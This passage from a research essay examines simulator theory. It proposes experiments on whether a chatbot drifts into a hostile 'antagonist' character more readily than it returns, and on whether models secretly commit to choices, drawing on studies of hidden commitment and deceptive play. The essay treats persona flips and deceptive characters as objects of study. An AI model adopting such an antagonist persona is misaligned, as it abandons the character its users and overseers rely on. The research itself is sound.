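Only the first result supports the elicitation claim as Nardo stated it. The second would support a weaker version, in which the opposite character remains relatively easy to elicit after training. That could matter to someone studying the network, but a developer would still have made stinginess less likely.

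Researchers could estimate how hard it is to elicit the character by counting the example lines needed before the model is more likely than not to answer in character, or by measuring the steering strength needed to reach the same point. Using both would be best, because a steering vector might become less effective after training for reasons unrelated to the character. They should repeat the test with several traits, including obscure ones, because *thoughts on the waluigi effect* predicts no reduction in difficulty for simple traits that are already common in the training data.

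*Character training side effects* covers the closely related question of how training a model on one written set of values affects its agreement with another. Such a study could test the elicitation claim if some pairs of value sets were opposites and others were unrelated.

### Is it harder to come back than to leave?

If the antagonist is hard to leave, as Nardo argues, a model should return from him less readily than it departs to him.

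Counting switches alone would be misleading. If every conversation starts with a good character, returns can never outnumber departures, because a model has to leave that character before it can come back. Suppose 40 out of 1,000 conversations turn hostile and 10 of those recover. Departures outnumber returns four to one, but the chance of departing was 4 per cent and the chance of returning was 25 per cent.

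*Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) avoids this problem in a study of models that abandon correct factual answers under pressure. It measures collapse only among questions where collapse was possible, and recovery only among questions where collapse happened. In one comparison, models returned to the correct answer in 68 of 126 collapsed cases (54 per cent) when the whole conversation stayed in the context. When the researchers removed the text that had triggered the collapse, recovery rose to 76 per cent. The same design would work for characters, although this study tested facts.

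For characters, half of the conversations should begin with ten polite replies from a guard and the other half with ten rude ones, with the travellers saying the same things in both. Rudeness is a better choice than corruption because a corrupt guard who hasn't asked for a bribe lately looks just like a reformed one. Each guard should then get a prompt to change. The two prompts should be matched for strength in a separate test on a guard with no history.

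If 20 per cent of the polite guards became rude and only 5 per cent of the rude guards became polite, the result would support Nardo's claim. Equal rates, or a higher rate of rude guards becoming polite, would count against it. Researchers should also test a neutral pair, such as a talkative guard and a quiet one, because models tend to keep doing whatever they have been doing. This tendency should make switches rare in both directions, whereas Nardo's argument predicts that the rates will differ mainly when one of the characters could be pretending.

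Running the same conversations without the prompts to change would show how much any difference between leaving and returning matters. If a model leaves the good character at a constant rate of *d* per turn and returns at a constant rate of *r*, it will eventually spend a fraction d / (d + r) of its turns as the antagonist. With a departure rate of 0.2 per cent, that fraction is 80 per cent if the return rate is 0.05 per cent and 25 per cent if it is 0.6 per cent.

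Researchers should run the test on base models as well as chat models, since post-training may return a chat model to the Assistant character regardless of what the antagonist does. They could also delete the rude replies from the context before testing whether the guard recovers. If he then became polite much more often, the rudeness would have persisted mainly because those replies were still in the context.

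## Do characters exist only across sampled continuations?

Simulator theory holds that a character exists only across all the texts one could sample from the model, and that no single step of the computation contains the character. This goes further than the claim that there is little to a character besides the text. That weaker claim would seem to be true of a rude guard if he became polite once a researcher had deleted his rude replies.

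The main argument that characters exist only across sampled continuations comes from Shanahan and colleagues, who use the game of twenty questions. A chatbot that has revealed its object as a piano, for example, may name a violin when the user regenerates the reply. They conclude that the chatbot never picked an object and only gave answers consistent with its earlier ones. They think its character is open in the same way, because the chatbot never commits to one well-specified role.

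### What the second answer shows

The example could support three claims of very different strength:

1. The model's output varies from one sample to the next.
2. The model has not settled on an object before it names one.
3. Nothing that belongs to a character lasts from one token to the next.

Whether regenerated replies vary doesn't by itself show whether the model had settled on an object. A model that had settled on a piano could still output "violin" once in fifty tries, because the program draws tokens at random and sometimes draws an unlikely one. At a temperature of 0, the program always takes the most probable token, so every reply would name the piano even if the model hadn't settled on it and the violin was almost as probable.

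The original and regenerated replies follow the same transcript, so they start from the same activations. The difference between the piano in one and the violin in the other therefore wasn't in the network beforehand. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) uses the term *deferred commitment* for the mistake of treating a later answer as evidence that the model had already made the choice.

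Unlike a person, a language model can't silently pick a piano the first time it plays a guessing game and a violin the second time if both games open with the same words. The text determines its activations, and a silent choice leaves no trace in the text. The model could still settle on one object for each transcript, such as a piano whenever the game opens with those exact words. Only experiments can show whether models do this.

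### Thinking of a number

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, told 17 models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without saying it. They wrote the model's acknowledgement themselves, then asked whether the number was 1, or 2, and so on, using a separate conversation for each question and repeating each conversation 200 times. An honest player with a number in mind would say "yes" to exactly one of the ten questions, so the ten rates of "yes" should add up to 1.

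For 11 of the models, the rates of "yes" answers added up to less than 0.05, because these models almost always said "no", whatever the number. When models did say "yes", it was most often to seven, the number people also tend to pick. One version of GPT-4o had a total of 1.085, but this good result was probably a coincidence, because its total was 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and 0.08 when the range was 1 to 20.

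Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that the models had no number in mind. The test seems at least as relevant to the idea of a superposition. Suppose a model is a mixture of honest players, each with a different number, and the player with seven has a weight of 0.6. The model would then say "yes" to seven 60 per cent of the time, and the ten rates would again add up to 1. A total near zero therefore rules out both a single player who has chosen a number and a mixture of such players, but a total of 1 can't distinguish between them.

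Shanahan and colleagues describe a set of objects that shrinks a little with each answer, which doesn't fit what most of these models do. A defender of simulator theory could account for this, perhaps correctly, by adding dishonest players to the mixture or by suggesting that the model is imitating people who usually hear wrong guesses.

In another game, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o pick an object and answer up to 250 comparisons, such as whether it was heavier than a cat. GPT-4o contradicted itself after about 75 questions on average and got through only 13.5 per cent of games without a contradiction. The researchers attribute this to the lack of a fixed object. But when they told the model its object at every step, it got through only 21 per cent of games, and 27.5 per cent when they also gave it the correct order of the objects. Most of the contradictions would probably have happened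 even with a fixed object, so they are weak evidence about whether the model had one.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, tried to track a model's choice through a game. They told the model to secretly pick one of ten numbered options, and a second model then asked it questions. After each turn, they copied the conversation, asked the model in the copy which option it had picked, and then discarded the copy. They set the temperature to 0 for the ordinary models, so the changes in those models' answers didn't come from random sampling.

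GPT-4o's answer changed on 43 per cent of turns when the options were numbers and 23 per cent when they were things such as animals. The answer changed at least once in every game. Luo and colleagues describe this as drift in the model's internal beliefs. They trained a smaller model to keep its answers close to the first one, which reduced the changes from 37 to 14 per cent of turns, but the answer still changed at least once in 95 per cent of games.

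Shkolnikov offers a simpler explanation, that the model had no belief that could drift. Each time the researchers ask, the model produces a new answer from a longer conversation. To test this, Shkolnikov told Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B to secretly choose one of ten options, then continued the conversation with the reply "DONE". When each model later had to name its choice, its answers were spread over the ten options.

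In a second version, the prompt said which option was the secret choice. Both models then gave that option a probability of about 99.9 per cent, and the drift almost disappeared. So the models could stay consistent with a stated choice for several turns, but an instruction to choose didn't seem to make them settle on an option.

This follows from logic alone when the choice differs between identical conversations, but when the transcript fixes the choice, the evidence is the less direct spread of later answers. Shkolnikov added a question about the choice before scoring the answers, and that question changes the activations. Ruling out an earlier preference would require examining the activations before the question.

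### What changes when the model can write notes

Shanahan and colleagues recognized that a chatbot could avoid the problem by recording its object in an internal monologue that the user can't see. Many recent models write hidden reasoning before they reply, but this may not help, because chat systems often discard the reasoning between turns.

*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) measured whether a model keeps the same secret word across branches of a conversation. The model picked a word, and a simple program guessed letters. After four turns, the researchers split the conversation into branches. In one branch, they asked the model to reveal its word. In each of the others, they asked whether the word was a particular candidate. There were five candidates, including the revealed word, and all of them fitted the letters so far. A game counted as consistent if the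 model confirmed the word it had revealed and rejected the rest. The researchers ran 50 games in each condition.

| What the model could read later | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public conversation only | 2% | 12% | 4% | 12% |
| All its earlier reasoning | 94% | 82% | 94% | 98% |
| A short private note, rewritten each turn | 76% | 98% | 92% | 100% |

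Keeping the reasoning helped less when the model played a patient with a secret illness. Qwen3 32B was consistent in only 16 per cent of those games, perhaps because it tended to reveal the illness.

When the reasoning is kept, the secret word is part of the text the network reads, so this resembles the version in which Shkolnikov stated the choice. Different games can then have different words because their texts differ. The model makes the choice when it samples the reasoning, and deleting the reasoning deletes the choice. *Lying to Win* (2026) requires the model to write down its selected object every turn, which makes it easier to spot when the model abandons a recorded choice. It doesn't test whether the model has made a choice without writing it down.

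Baldelli and colleagues also present a proof that a chatbot without private memory can't both leave more than one word possible and answer consistently. Suppose "jazz" and "fuzz" both fit the conversation, and the player guesses J. The answer should be yes for "jazz" and no for "fuzz". But the chatbot's answer depends only on the conversation, which is the same in both cases, so it can't be right for both words.

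The proof rules out a word that varies between games while the conversation stays the same, but it doesn't seem to rule out a chatbot that always plays "jazz" after the same opening line. All its answers could fit "jazz", and the player still couldn't deduce the word from the rules. The low scores in the first row of the table therefore give better evidence than the proof does that these models don't settle on a word in this way.

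Huang and colleagues tested models on a number trick. The model thinks of four numbers, repeats them, and then moves and removes some of them. If it does this correctly, the last number left always matches one it set aside earlier. The researchers scripted the model's replies up to the final question, which asked for both numbers. Without written reasoning, most models gave matching numbers less than 6 per cent of the time. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, wrote its reasoning only after the final question and always gave matching numbers.

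But DeepSeek-R1 could have invented four numbers at the end, worked through the whole trick and reported the results, without having any numbers in mind before that. In the game with numbers from 1 to 10, each question came in a separate conversation, so a number invented in one needn't match a number invented in another. DeepSeek-R1's total in that game was 0.64, well short of 1.

### Choices that appear before the answer

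Models do settle some things before they write them. Beckmann and Butlin describe an experiment in which Claude had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". A feature for "rabbit" was active at the line break, before Claude wrote a second line ending in "rabbit".

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, measured when this happens in a simple task. They had Qwen3-4B-Instruct decide whether the sum of four numbers was even and give its verdict on the last of five lines. At every token before the verdict, they calculated how strongly the model favoured one verdict over the other:

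δ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

A verdict counted as settled once the eventual answer had at least 88 per cent of the probability and never lost the lead afterwards. On average, this happened about 17 tokens before the verdict appeared. In a different task, which asked whether one sum was larger than another, it happened 31 tokens before. Some of the settled verdicts were wrong, so δ tracked the model's eventual answer rather than the correct one.

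The researchers could also read δ from the activations at one layer, with correlations between 0.93 and 0.96. These readings worked less well on prompts worded differently, and changing the activations shifted δ without reliably changing the verdict.

*Hidden Commitment* (2026) suggests that other choices form late. It gives models two documents that support different answers and looks for a direction that shows which document the model will follow. In Qwen, a reading near the answer distinguished the two cases almost perfectly, while readings from the end of the prompt were much weaker.

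So a model does sometimes settle on something before stating it. In these cases, the rhyme and the mention of a carrot strongly favour "rabbit", and a sum has a right answer. But in twenty questions, several secret objects may fit the text equally well, and choosing between them wouldn't help the model predict what comes next unless something in the text depended on the choice.

### What lasts between tokens

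The strongest claim is that nothing belonging to a character lasts from one token to the next. Beckmann and Butlin attribute a view close to this to the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who argued in 2025 that the links between steps are too weak for anyone to persist through a conversation. On their account of his view, only the transcript and the model's unchanging parameters connect one step with the next, and the impression of a continuing conversational partner is an illusion.

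Beckmann and Butlin reply that this leaves out the stored results of earlier steps. At each layer, the network computes a key vector and a value vector for every token. The key works roughly like an index entry, and the value contains the information. When the network processes a later token, it finds the relevant keys and adds their values to its current activations. The feature for "rabbit" can reach later words this way, so the network doesn't have to compute the rhyme again at each one.

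They estimate the number of links in Llama 3 70B at token 101 by multiplying 8 sets of keys and values per layer by 80 layers and 100 earlier tokens:

8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000

Each link carries 128 numbers, far more than a list of words, but this figure measures the capacity of the links, not how much they contain about a character. The text of a railway timetable has just as many links at token 101. Beckmann and Butlin's experiment is better evidence. They edited the stored values at the Assistant's past tokens, and this changed what the model called itself while the text stayed the same.

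Birch could answer that the network computed all those values from the transcript. Beckmann and Butlin acknowledge that services usually rebuild them from the transcript when a conversation moves to another server. The rebuilt values are almost identical to the originals. The transcript and the model's parameters therefore determine essentially all the information in the stored values.

Birch therefore seems right that a character has no private past beyond the text. If the same model writes two border guards who have said the same things in the same scene, the guards can't have different secrets. Beckmann and Butlin also seem right that more than words passes between steps, since features the network computed earlier affect what it writes later, and some of those features concern who is speaking.

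The two accounts have different implications when someone edits the stored values. If an edit makes a guard hostile, the guard should remain hostile when the service copies those values to a new server, but the edit disappears if the service rebuilds them from the transcript. In ordinary use, copying and rebuilding give almost the same result, and people could reasonably disagree about whether a state has lasted if the network can always reconstruct it.

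Switching to a different model makes a larger difference, because the new model can't use the old keys and values and has to compute its own from the transcript. It might drop the plan to end the line with "rabbit" and end it with "habit" instead. David Chalmers, another philosopher, holds that we are talking to a *thread*, a series of model runs in which each takes over the conversation from the one before. On this view, the conversational partner survives the switch. Beckmann and Butlin think a new mind takes over. Simulator theory could partly match their view, because the new model would assign different probabilities to the possible continuations of the same transcript.

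### Decode the object, then resample the reveal

Twenty questions could give a much clearer answer if researchers both read the model's activations and sampled its replies repeatedly. Suppose a model has to secretly choose one object from a list, and its answers leave only a piano, a violin and a trumpet.

The researchers would first need a way to read the object from the model's activations. They could train a decoder on games in which the prompt states the model's secret, so the right answer is known. They should then test it on prompts that also mention the model's choice from an earlier, finished game, as some of Shkolnikov's prompts do. If the decoder outputs the old object, it is probably detecting any object the prompt singles out. They should train it on several wordings, since the readings that Zhang and colleagues tested didn't transfer well.

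Next, they would apply the decoder to games in which the prompt doesn't state the secret. They should take the reading before anyone asks the model to name the object, because the question could prompt it to make one up. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) uses a similar precaution, taking several readings that exclude tokens from the answer.

They would then sample the reveal 1,000 times from the same transcript, which would be enough to estimate a share of 30 per cent to within about three percentage points. The sampling temperature should be 1. If the model gives the piano a probability of 0.6 and the violin 0.4, a temperature of 0.1 would make it output "piano" 98 per cent of the time, and the model would look as though it had chosen the piano.

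Finally, they would swap the decoded readings for the piano and the violin, leave the text unchanged, and sample another 1,000 reveals. The possible results include these:

| | The model has settled on one object | It stores a spread of objects | It stores no choice before the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading before the question | Piano throughout the game | Piano 50%, violin 30%, trumpet 20% | No better than a guess from the text |
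| 1,000 reveals | Nearly all piano | About 500 piano, 300 violin, 200 trumpet | Any frequencies |
| After the swap | Nearly all violin | About 300 piano, 500 violin, 200 trumpet | No consistent change |

As with the corrupt guard's bribes, the reading can predict only how often each object is named, not which one a particular reveal will name. Its predictions have to match the observed frequencies across many different games.

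Naming a piano 1,000 times wouldn't be enough to show that the model has committed to one, because it might just tend to name pianos when someone asks for an instrument. The swap helps distinguish commitment from this tendency. If the model has settled on a piano, the swap should also change its answers to other questions, such as whether the object has a keyboard. A random change of the same size should have no such effect.

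The swap can also test whether the choice lasts between tokens. The researchers would make the swap only at the token where the model says it has chosen, then add several scripted turns before the reveal. If the model still names the violin instead of the piano, the altered choice must have reached the reveal through the stored keys and values, because the text is the same.

### Reading the choice in plain English

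A decoder trained on ten objects can find only those ten. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) present a more open-ended method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They train one language model to describe an activation vector in words and a second to reconstruct the vector from the description alone. The training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. The trained systems recover 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations.

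Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied this to the "grab it" couplet in Claude Opus 4.6. At the line break, the description mentioned a rabbit several times, although no rabbit had appeared in the text. It also mentioned "habit", so the model may have had more than one rhyme available. The researchers then edited the description, replacing the rabbit with a mouse, "habit" with "house", and carrots with cheese. They converted both versions back into activations and steered the model with the difference. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but the steering worked only about half the time and sometimes produced odd lines.

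In the game of twenty questions, researchers could generate many descriptions of the same activations and count how often each object appears. But the describing model might introduce an object that isn't represented in the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions sometimes include false details that fit the general theme, so a description might name a piano because the conversation is about musical instruments, even if the target model hasn't chosen an object. Details that recur at neighbouring tokens are more likely to be right, but a plausible guess could recur too. The descriptions would be most useful for suggesting candidate objects, which researchers could then test by editing the activations and resampling the turn where the model reveals its object.

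### A fact about many texts

If the decoder finds nothing, there can still be a definite spread of possible objects. Suppose the model begins its reveal with "It was an instrument" in 60 per cent of samples and "It was an animal" in the rest. Once it has written "instrument", it goes on to name a piano half the time. The overall probability of a piano is then

P(piano) = 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3

The network computes the 0.5 only in runs where "instrument" has already appeared. Before the reveal, it may have no quantity that represents a piano, let alone the 30 per cent chance of one. The 30 per cent is still a fact about the model, and anyone can check it by sampling 1,000 reveals and counting the pianos. Weather forecasters similarly run a simulation many times and may find a storm in 30 per cent of the runs.

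As with the weights on characters, a powerful enough decoder could calculate the 30 per cent from the activations. The claim that no single step contains a character matters only if it means there is no simple quantity that the network uses for this purpose and that a researcher could change.

Researchers can also test the spread without looking at the activations. Suppose 50 per cent of reveals name a piano, 30 per cent a violin and 20 per cent a trumpet. Researchers can return to the point before the reveal and ask, "Do you blow into it?" A mixture of honest players would answer "yes" 20 per cent of the time. After a "no", the trumpet is ruled out, and the piano's share should rise to 50/80, or 62.5 per cent. If the model nearly always answers "no", or if the violin becomes the most common object, a set of honest players with fixed objects doesn't describe its behaviour. Many of the models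 that Huang and colleagues tested would probably fail this test, since they answered "no" to almost every number.

Some traits of a simulated character may be fixed at a given point in a conversation while others are still open. If a border guard has just shouted at a traveller, the activations may already represent the bad temper that will shape his next line. His home town may not be represented in the network until the traveller asks about it. Researchers could sample 1,000 continuations from the same point and have the traveller ask where the guard comes from. If he is bad-tempered in nearly all of them but comes from dozens of different towns, they should look for his temper in the activations before the question, and for his home town only after it.
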